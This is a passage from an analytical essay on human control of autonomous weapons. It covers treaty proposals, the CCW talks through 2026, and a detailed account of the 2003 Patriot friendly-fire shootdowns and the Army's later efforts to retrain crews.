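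Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. Overseers who missed them would get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. Telling operators afterward which errors were planted might reduce the damage to trust. But a false track planted in a live weapon system could cause an accident.

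The most contentious remedy is less automation. Manzey and colleagues recommended medium levels where people need to keep their manual skills, because participants who had used the most automated version of the aid did worse when they returned to manual work. But automation also frees attention. Bainbridge cites research by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young showing that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators had to find and fire on targets while handling a ground robot. Too many complex tasks at once hurt their performance, and giving the robot some autonomy let them concentrate on the harder work. Hawley himself accepts a high level of automation against large missile attacks.

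Bainbridge thought neither training nor a better display would be enough for failures that unfold within a few seconds. A process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and she thought engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. That advice is hard to apply to missile defense, because going without missile defense also gets people killed. It is easier to apply to weapons that a force could do without, or could use only where a mistake would do little harm.

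## The case for exercising control before launch

If some failures unfold too quickly for anyone to stop them, as Bainbridge thought, people might do better to exercise control earlier, when they choose a weapon and decide where to send it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons and defenders of US policy have both reached that conclusion, though they disagree about most other things in this field. Treaty supporters want legal limits on what these weapons may attack, where and for how long, and a ban on some of them. Defenders of US policy think a commander exercises enough judgment by authorizing a tested weapon for a known purpose. Neither group objects to an abort button, but they don't want a weapon's safety to depend on someone pressing it in time.

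### Limits on the weapon

Treaty supporters start from the harm an uncaught error can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack drone searches for armored vehicles and misidentifies one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as a target. If it watches a short stretch of road for 20 minutes and sees 50 civilian vehicles, it will find a false target about once in 20 missions. If it searches a district for six hours and sees 10,000, it will find about ten false targets per mission. A cap of one attack per mission would limit the damage to a single wrong strike. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks work even if the operator has stopped paying attention.

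In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, proposed two further limits to the experts negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can become lawful targets because of their location, purpose or use, but they can also lose that status, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An operator could rightly approve an attack on the bus while it carried soldiers, but a weapon that found it after it had gone back to civilian use would still kill civilians. A tank is much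 less likely to change status, so the limit removes a mistake that an operator would otherwise have to catch.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Its proposed ban covers weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact," which echoes the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The comparison fits because whoever lays a mine makes the last human decision about it, and nobody can stop it when a child steps on it. States addressed that problem with limits such as fenced minefields and mines that destroy themselves, and most later agreed to a ban.

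Human Rights Watch proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. States would also have to ensure that all other autonomous weapons are used only with meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the 2023 US directive with a Harvard law clinic, objects that the US standard doesn't specify what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It prefers the word "control" because control includes the physical act as well as the mental judgment. Treaty supporters like Human Rights Watch still want people to be able to intervene, but as a backup to these limits.

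The ICRC's limits on targets would protect civilians more than friendly forces. A rule against attacking anything but military objects would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down, because the Tornado was a military object. Patriot batteries also meet many of the limits that treaty supporters propose, because they already stay in one place and defend a known area against aircraft and missiles.

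### Judgment at the point of authorization

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, makes the best-known argument against "loop" language. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that talk of people in, on or out of the loop implies continuous supervision of each weapon, which even many conventional weapons don't have. An army can't recall an artillery shell, so it controls its shells by knowing roughly where they will land and deciding whether to fire.

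He works through cases of increasing difficulty:

- **Phalanx.** This rapid-fire gun has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats to track by hand. Horowitz finds human judgment in the command decision to use the gun and in the sailor's decision to switch modes.
- **A future air-to-air missile.** A commander authorizes force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its target by computer vision. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares it with existing radar-guided missiles and says the main difference is a smarter seeker.
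- **An uncrewed combat aircraft.** A commander sends it into an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers, and its software picks out the individual planes. The commander remains accountable for the mission.
- **An autonomous tank.** It could meet so many kinds of target and situation that Horowitz expects it to need close supervision and a narrower mission, at least with current AI.

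His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, one with less variety and confusion. He accepts the phrase "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, though he finds it awkward even there. He writes that the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests more supervision than many precision-guided weapons receive.

The comparison with existing missiles is persuasive when an operator fires at particular aircraft a short distance away. It is less persuasive for the uncrewed aircraft, because the commander approves a category of target and the software later chooses specific targets within it, possibly in circumstances the commander didn't foresee. The commander therefore has to rely much more on testing.

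Testing can supply that confidence, but it takes a lot of trials. If a weapon makes no wrong attacks in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 engagements therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the force will use the weapon, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't cover. A software update that changes how the weapon classifies targets would, strictly speaking, require new trials.

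Under this account, soldiers still need training, but they have to learn different things. The commander has to understand what the tests covered and recognize when a mission falls outside them. The Phalanx operator has to know when to turn automatic mode on and off. That is more manageable than spotting one false track during a long watch, because the operator can think about it before the shooting starts.

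In its early years, the Pentagon's senior review seems to have added little to ordinary testing. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

### What meaningful human control requires

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer says so, without understanding the situation, has no useful control. *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by the group's Richard Moyes, lists four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the setting. People should judge and act in time, and be able to intervene before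 it is too late. Finally, someone should be accountable.

Of the main accounts, Moyes's comes closest to requiring a trained operator who can intervene. Users can't have accurate information about a weapon unless someone has taught them how it works. But the account requires only a "potential" for timely intervention, and its other elements apply mostly before an attack begins.

Horowitz wrote his own version with Paul Scharre in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under it, operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. Engineers should design and test the weapon, and forces should train its operators, to ensure effective control over its use. This version explicitly requires training but not an override after launch.

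The most developed philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions on a system made up of people and machines:

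1. **Tracking.** The system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behavior would change accordingly.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

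The scout drone that keeps returning to the parking lot fails the tracking condition because its commander's purpose, to watch the road, has no effect on where it goes. Giving an operator a working abort button might not help, because a button that nobody has reason to press doesn't make the drone respond to that purpose. But a drone that reliably breaks off its attack when a school bus drives up could meet the condition with nobody watching.

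So neither condition requires an operator who can intervene at the last moment. Tracing does require understanding, but the person who has it could be an engineer or a commander far from the console. In practice, tracking is hard for a machine that fires on its own. Few if any weapons can recognize that a soldier is surrendering. Designers can avoid some of that difficulty by keeping the weapon away from places where such reasons to hold fire arise, for example by letting it attack only warships on the open sea. The philosophers' theory therefore gives some support to the limits the ICRC wants, although it doesn't settle whether they should be law.

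The theory also sets no threshold for how many relevant reasons a weapon must respond to, or how reliably, so two governments could accept both conditions and still disagree about almost every weapon.

### Training, bias and deactivation in the UN text

The experts under the CCW spent three years on a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control," combining the American term, "judgement," with "control," the term its critics prefer. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator intervening, so the draft's measures deal mostly with what people do beforehand.

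States should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it carries out. They should keep it within a defined perimeter, use it only against "military objects," and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's involvement.

Two provisions concern training. The first is that states should train commanders and operators to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The second, listed under accountability next to a provision on understandable interfaces, is that states should train personnel to understand the rules for using the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures because the campaign regards users' understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. Listing training as a route to accountability invites the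 kind of blame that Elish warned about.

The text calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but suggests no method and does not call for tests of whether operators can catch a failure.

The clause on deactivation does not guarantee that an operator can stop a weapon. Under it, states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. A state could follow the clause with a drone that shuts down after 40 minutes and has no abort command. The timer would limit the harm from a malfunction, but an operator who noticed the malfunction in the fifth minute could not shut the drone down for the next 35.

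All of these measures use "should," and the December text was a working draft. By July 2026 the experts had dropped the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked them to restore it.

### What the states agreed in 2026

Treaty supporters went into the last expert session with more than 70 states ready to use the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

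The experts adopted a final report by consensus on September 4. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

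Even the order of the words was in dispute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control," but the phrase In den Bosch used was "control and human judgment," which a state could read as allowing software to supply the control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

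Russia also told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law. But it wanted each state to choose the form of that control, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

The convention's Review Conference in November had to decide what came next. Austria, Brazil and five other states proposed negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened in closed sessions. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so the account is partisan, though detailed. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions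 and restrictions was gone.

The November 21 agreement gives states until 2028 to negotiate but does not commit them to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see it less favorably. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can also block an agreement in 2028. Unless states negotiate elsewhere, each country will continue to largely set its own policy on operator training and deactivation for at least two more years.

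### Whether testing and command responsibility are enough

The main disagreement is over who should be able to loosen the limits. A careful commander would already confine the attack drone to its stretch of road, but after a week of losses may want it to cover the whole district for six hours. Under US policy, commanders and reviewers largely make that decision, and the department can waive its senior review. Treaty supporters want some limits that commanders cannot waive, because they expect commanders to face the most pressure to loosen them when their judgment is worst.

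Command responsibility is a weaker check than it sounds because it works mainly by making commanders expect consequences afterward. It should deter a commander from using a weapon in a setting that the testers warned about. It does much less to prevent errors that neither the testers nor the commander foresaw, and machine-learning systems may produce more of these.

There are also some reasonable arguments against binding limits. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Inspectors would struggle to verify limits on area and duration, which may be software settings that a force can change in minutes. Strict limits could also rule out a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the one a force would use instead. Russia argued in September that autonomous weapons have large advantages of this kind, but it gave no figures.

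The two camps are closest on weapons that target people. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine a force proving that an autonomous weapon works against ships or planes than against individual people, who can be hard to identify as combatants. The ICRC would ban the weapons he considers hardest to validate, while US policy would allow the military to deploy one that passed review. A legal limit seems most worthwhile for these weapons, because testers can't stage a realistic sample of surrenders, injuries and civilians carrying tools that look like rifles. For a weapon that attacks only warships far from shore, good testing and an informed commander might be enough.

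Both approaches suit a missile better than an air defense battery. A missile has one launch, so a person can decide beforehand whether to fire it. A battery in automatic mode may run for hours and fire several times. A commander who authorizes that mode at noon cannot know that a friendly jet with a dead transponder will fly into range at four. Unless someone has switched the mode off by then, the jet's safety depends on the crew.

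## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the retraining that followed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets in separate incidents, killing three aviators. British and American officers investigated, and the Army Research Laboratory then spent about five years trying to change how Patriot crews trained and worked. Much of the American record is classified. The main public source is Hawley, who led the laboratory's effort and had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992. He is well informed but not neutral, though a British inquiry and the Defense Science Board (2005) reached some of the same conclusions.

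### An automatic mode from another mission

Patriot's automatic mode differed so much from its semi-automatic mode that Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's rules came from. He learned that they were linked to Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed only briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot at the edge of space would have mattered little compared with a warhead that got through, but Patriot operates in more crowded airspace, where a mistaken shot can kill a friendly crew.

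In Hawley's view, the Army never fully grasped how much this difference mattered, and some in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred operating mode. Early studies by Hawley and others supported the opposite view, at least for use against aircraft, and the guidance that came with Patriot in 1984 was not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergency. Upgrades beginning in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds.

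Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, part of a Pentagon history of the war, includes one person's recollection of spending two hours in a chemical suit because radar had mistaken returning American B-52s for Scuds. But Patriot hit no friendly aircraft, and the Army came home confident. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defense and urged caution to the people who developed Patriot and its training, but he "got nowhere."

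Operational tests also showed that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley's review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers, recounts that developers did not fully fix the problem and that operator training did not cover it. The Army relied on operators to override the computer's mistakes as a safeguard but never tested how well they could do so.

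### False missiles before the war

In 2003 Patriot was used to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. It found that crews worked under a largely automatic protocol and had learned to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack.

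With that ratio, even a very accurate computer produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose it mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would show about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong.

Real crews saw many more false tracks than that. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, spent the weeks before the invasion in Kuwait with a Patriot battalion and watched false missiles appear on its screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes one case in which an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations center and yelled at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the news crew they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

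The battalion's soldiers tried to work out how to tell false tracks from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice. Although a battery in Jordan had already seen the same problem, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs. The optimists' case for trained operators assumes that instructors know a system's flaws and can rehearse them with crews. Crews in Kuwait could not rehearse this one, and some apparently were never warned about it.

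### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's public record of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), identifies several points at which someone might have prevented the shootdown.

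One problem arose long before the jet reached the battery. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query. The ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before engine start, and it worked. But investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The navigator checked the switches, which were in the right positions. The crew could have followed a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but only if they had known about the fault.

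The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and a jet starting its descent met them. The operators saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track and got no answer. They could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because the battery had not loaded the codes. Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left it working.

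Battalion headquarters might have recognized the jet. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The investigators thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to identify the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

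That left the decision to the operators, who had about one minute to make it, according to the Ministry of Defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. They also thought a missile was about to hit their own radar, which made it hard to wait.

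Hawley gives a much shorter time for the decision, less than 10 seconds. The British figure may cover the whole encounter and Hawley's only the time left after the crew's checks, but neither source explains why they differ. The difference matters for training because a crew with 10 seconds could do little more than follow a habit, while a practiced crew with a minute could do a useful check, such as watching whether the track kept heading for the radar.

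Rules meant to protect friendly aircraft did not protect the Tornado. A Patriot battery commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* explained that crews could not engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its transponder had failed. That rule applied only to objects the computer had classified as aircraft. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, but the computer had classified it as a missile.

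US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British account says the operators decided to fire, so they seem to have made an error of commission by accepting the computer's wrong classification. If so, requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators would have approved the shot.

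### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, some units therefore left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Anyone who did so while the computer had a track it classified as a missile was approving a shot, whether or not they realized it.

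Navy pilots knew about the danger too. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003). He was flying near Karbala in central Iraq with another F/A-18 just after midnight on April 2.

A Patriot battery reported a missile to its battalion's command center, and seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported one too. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same real missile, according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic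 mode for ballistic missiles, so the order released Patriot missiles, which killed White.

The accounts disagree on two points. According to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered a launch, while Hawley says it ordered launchers to ready status. Riggs supports Hawley, citing unnamed sources who described an order to bring the launchers up to operate. According to the summary, crews also mistook the jet for a missile, whereas Hawley attributes the track to radar interference. He says there was no missile, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find one, it found the F/A-18. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that both could be partly right, because two similar radars tracking one aircraft might create a "ghost" missile. The matter is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic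 data recorders were working.

Several people could have stopped the engagement. This table combines the accounts of Hawley, Riggs and Central Command.

| Who | What they saw and knew | What might have stopped the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Crew that first reported the track | A missile symbol. | Checking the track's speed before reporting a missile. |
| Tactical director | A missile track that other batteries seemed to confirm, and a second, unidentified target. The director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. | Asking about the mode, or leaving the launchers on standby until someone had checked the track. |
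| Crew of Echo, the battery that fired | A missile launched from inside Iraq and due to land on their own position. It looked unlike the false tracks they had seen before. The radar also showed friendly aircraft in the region. | Opening the data page that shows whether a target is moving like a missile or an aircraft. The missiles left before anyone could check it. |
| Anyone able to abort the missiles in flight | The same convincing track, and a few seconds later a display showing the target destroyed. | An abort command. The Army's board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to justify one. |

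The agreement between the batteries was probably the most misleading part of this. If two radars each produce a false missile once in 100 tracks for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same track only once in 10,000, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if one cause, such as interference between them, produces false missiles on both radars, the second report adds almost no evidence. "Check another source" is good advice only if the other source can't fail in the same way, so operators need to know which of their sources fail independently.

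Two crews in the same battalion held fire, according to Riggs's sources. About 100 miles to the south, the label for the surviving F/A-18 on Alpha battery's screen changed from unknown target to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to check the flight data more closely and did not shoot. The next day, Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command center. Echo had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

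Alpha's decision is the best evidence in this case that people can override a mistaken computer, even against orders. But it depended heavily on time, because Alpha was farther from the supposed threat and had time to check. Echo's decision is harder to credit to good judgment. The battery had just destroyed a friendly jet, and 15 missiles at once must have looked implausible, but a crew that has stopped trusting its display might also ignore a real attack.

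### How much two shootdowns prove

Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, two were fratricides, a rate of 18 percent. The Army considered that unacceptable, but such a small sample can't establish how often Patriot crews make this mistake. If the engagements were independent and equally risky, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2 to 52 percent. But they were neither, because the Tornado shootdown led commanders to change their procedures, and that change helped cause the loss of the F/A-18.

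The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had correctly engaged 98 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two shootdowns would have produced a rate of 2 percent, even though the crews would have been no better at recognizing friendly aircraft. Measured against all coalition sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000, but many of those flights never came near a battery.

Nobody seems to have recorded how often crews correctly held fire on a false track, which would be the most useful figure for judging overrides. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If many of them appeared when a battery could have fired, crews rejected far more false missiles than they shot at. But some appeared before the war, and others may have vanished before anyone had to decide whether to fire. The two shootdowns show that trained crews can fail to reject a false track, but not that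 they usually do.

### Poor training and individual blame

The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment." It also objected that the Army had put such a lethal system in the hands of "crews trained to such a limited standard." That standard was Table VIII, the entry-level certification for Patriot crews. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that experienced soldiers described it as a "learners permit." Passing Table VIII showed that a crew could handle ordinary situations in which things were what they appeared to be.

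The board nevertheless recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to terminate the F/A-18 engagement after launch. Hawley, who thought the crews had only done as they were trained, considered this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The board knew the track was false when it reviewed the evidence, while the officer had only seconds to decide and a display that appeared to confirm the track.

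The board's position has some merit. Knowing what mode the batteries are in is a basic part of a tactical director's job, and Alpha's officers showed that someone could question a missile track under pressure. But the board's own criticism of training weakens the case for a reprimand. If crews practiced only routine drills, the Army had little reason to expect good judgment in a situation no drill covered. It also had little time to train anyone on the standby arrangement, which was less than two weeks old. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to The Washington Post.

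Accident analysts have a broader objection to investigations that stop at the operator's error. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examines the Tornado shootdown using a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson holds that accidents most often happen when a controller's picture of a process differs from what the process is doing, and that investigators should ask what caused the difference. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well, because the tactical director thought the order would prepare the launchers, and nothing in the word "ready" indicated otherwise.

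Training was also only one of many problems. The British board listed eight groups of contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, one of which covered both crew training and firing doctrine. The Defense Science Board named three main shortfalls. The first was Mode 4 identification, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The second was that air defense systems shared so little data that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone." The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, including its displays and software. Better-trained operators might have coped with some of these problems, but they would have been making up for faults in equipment and planning that other people should have fixed.

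### What the laboratory recommended

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A team from the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and fall reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train. It reported in October that designers had automated Patriot without thinking enough about what would be left for people to do, and that crews had then relied on the automation too much.

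The team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains that soldiers should decide whether to fire through conscious problem solving, not by simply accepting the computer's recommendation.

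Hawley and colleagues' main complaint about training was that the Army taught air battles in much the same way as packing up and moving a battery. Soldiers can learn to pack up as a fixed sequence of tasks, each graded by an instructor, but an air battle has no fixed sequence. A trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle, so Hawley's team wanted standards for the job as a whole.

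Hawley and Mares proposed training crews in two stages. Crews would first develop routine expertise by practicing ordinary engagements until they could perform them reliably, then develop adaptive expertise by working through ambiguous situations in which the computer might be wrong. Instructors would need recent experience of the job and would have to explain why a decision was good or bad, soon enough for the crew to try again.

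The training would also need many different scenarios. After about three uses with the same trainees, a scenario loses its value because they recognize it and start to game it. The Defense Science Board had asked for "unbriefed surprises," but Hawley and Mares warned against simply copying the events of 2003 into the simulator, because crews would learn to spot those two problems and might miss the next one. Crews also had to avoid distrusting the computer altogether, since it would be right most of the time.

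All this would take a lot of time. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The estimate comes from general research on expertise rather than studies of Patriot crews, and nobody has shown that 5,000 hours would have saved either jet. The Army might have helped with a much smaller change, by telling every crew that friendly aircraft were appearing as missiles and drilling them to check a track's speed first. Crews would then have had a specific reason to doubt the display.

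### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the quickest change was to restrict Patriot units rather than retrain them. The Air Force barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. There was often too little time to get approval for a shot at a ballistic missile, so Hawley thought this amounted to taking Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. They probably protect friendly aircraft, but partly by accepting a greater risk that a real missile gets through.

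The Army also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Commanders had tried to do the same thing by putting launchers on standby, but that had caused confusion over what "ready" meant. Weapon Safe was a better remedy for the tactical director's mistake than telling officers to remember the mode. It would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, however, because the Patriot crew had apparently decided to fire.

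The Army also experimented with a larger command center because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements alone. It later modified its chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions. Instructors began including incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

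These reforms address what went wrong in 2003 fairly directly, but the first large test of whether crews had become better at dealing with the unexpected was discouraging. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems from the war. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent," according to Hawley. Testers often rewrote events to work around what the soldiers could not do, which made the test easier and less informative.

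To show what better training might look like, the laboratory and the Air Defense School later gave soldiers from a working Patriot unit separate training equipment, new lessons and expert instructors who coached them as they practiced. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results but gives no scores or comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the soldiers improved. The Army then let units acquire the equipment but did little to adopt the coaching, which Hawley's team regarded as the most important part.

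Army procedure helps explain why. If evaluators find an equipment fault during a test, the program manager must produce a "get well" plan, which the evaluators monitor, but if they find poor training, they can only notify the responsible commands, which need not reply. As Hawley described it after the 2006 test, a bad display could therefore delay a system's release, while a crew's lack of preparation was left to be fixed later.

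### What remained unrepaired

The problem remained after another round of testing. In 2011, Armed Forces Journal quoted the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, who concluded that Patriot's growing complexity required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Gilmore's office evaluates weapons independently of the Army, so his conclusion supports Hawley's criticism from outside Hawley's team.

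In 2017 Hawley still found training too short. The Army had mostly added material to older courses without making them much longer. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. This wastes even good training, because a unit may spend two years developing an expert crew, then reassign it and have to start again with novices.

Errors like those of 2003 also continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen or explicitly trained for. Nearly 14 years of attention had not eliminated these errors, and Hawley gives no error rate that would show whether they had become less common. Because the Army never gave most crews the long, coached training that the laboratory recommended, the errors are weak evidence about what that training could achieve. They are stronger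 evidence that a force can recognize a training problem, agree with much of the diagnosis and still not make the expensive changes.

In June 2025 American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian ballistic missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar without casualties among their personnel, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Patriot also did well against missiles in 2003, when it probably hit all nine of the Iraqi missiles it engaged. But Hawley traced the Army's overconfidence before the shootdowns to Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, so success against missiles does not justify spending less time teaching crews to question the display.

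## What other military accidents show about intervention

Military accidents suggest that crews need to learn more than when to doubt a display. In 2003, false missile tracks and a misunderstood mode led Patriot crews to shoot down friendly jets. In other accidents, one crew shot down an airliner that its computer had tracked correctly, and another lost control of a ship whose steering worked throughout.

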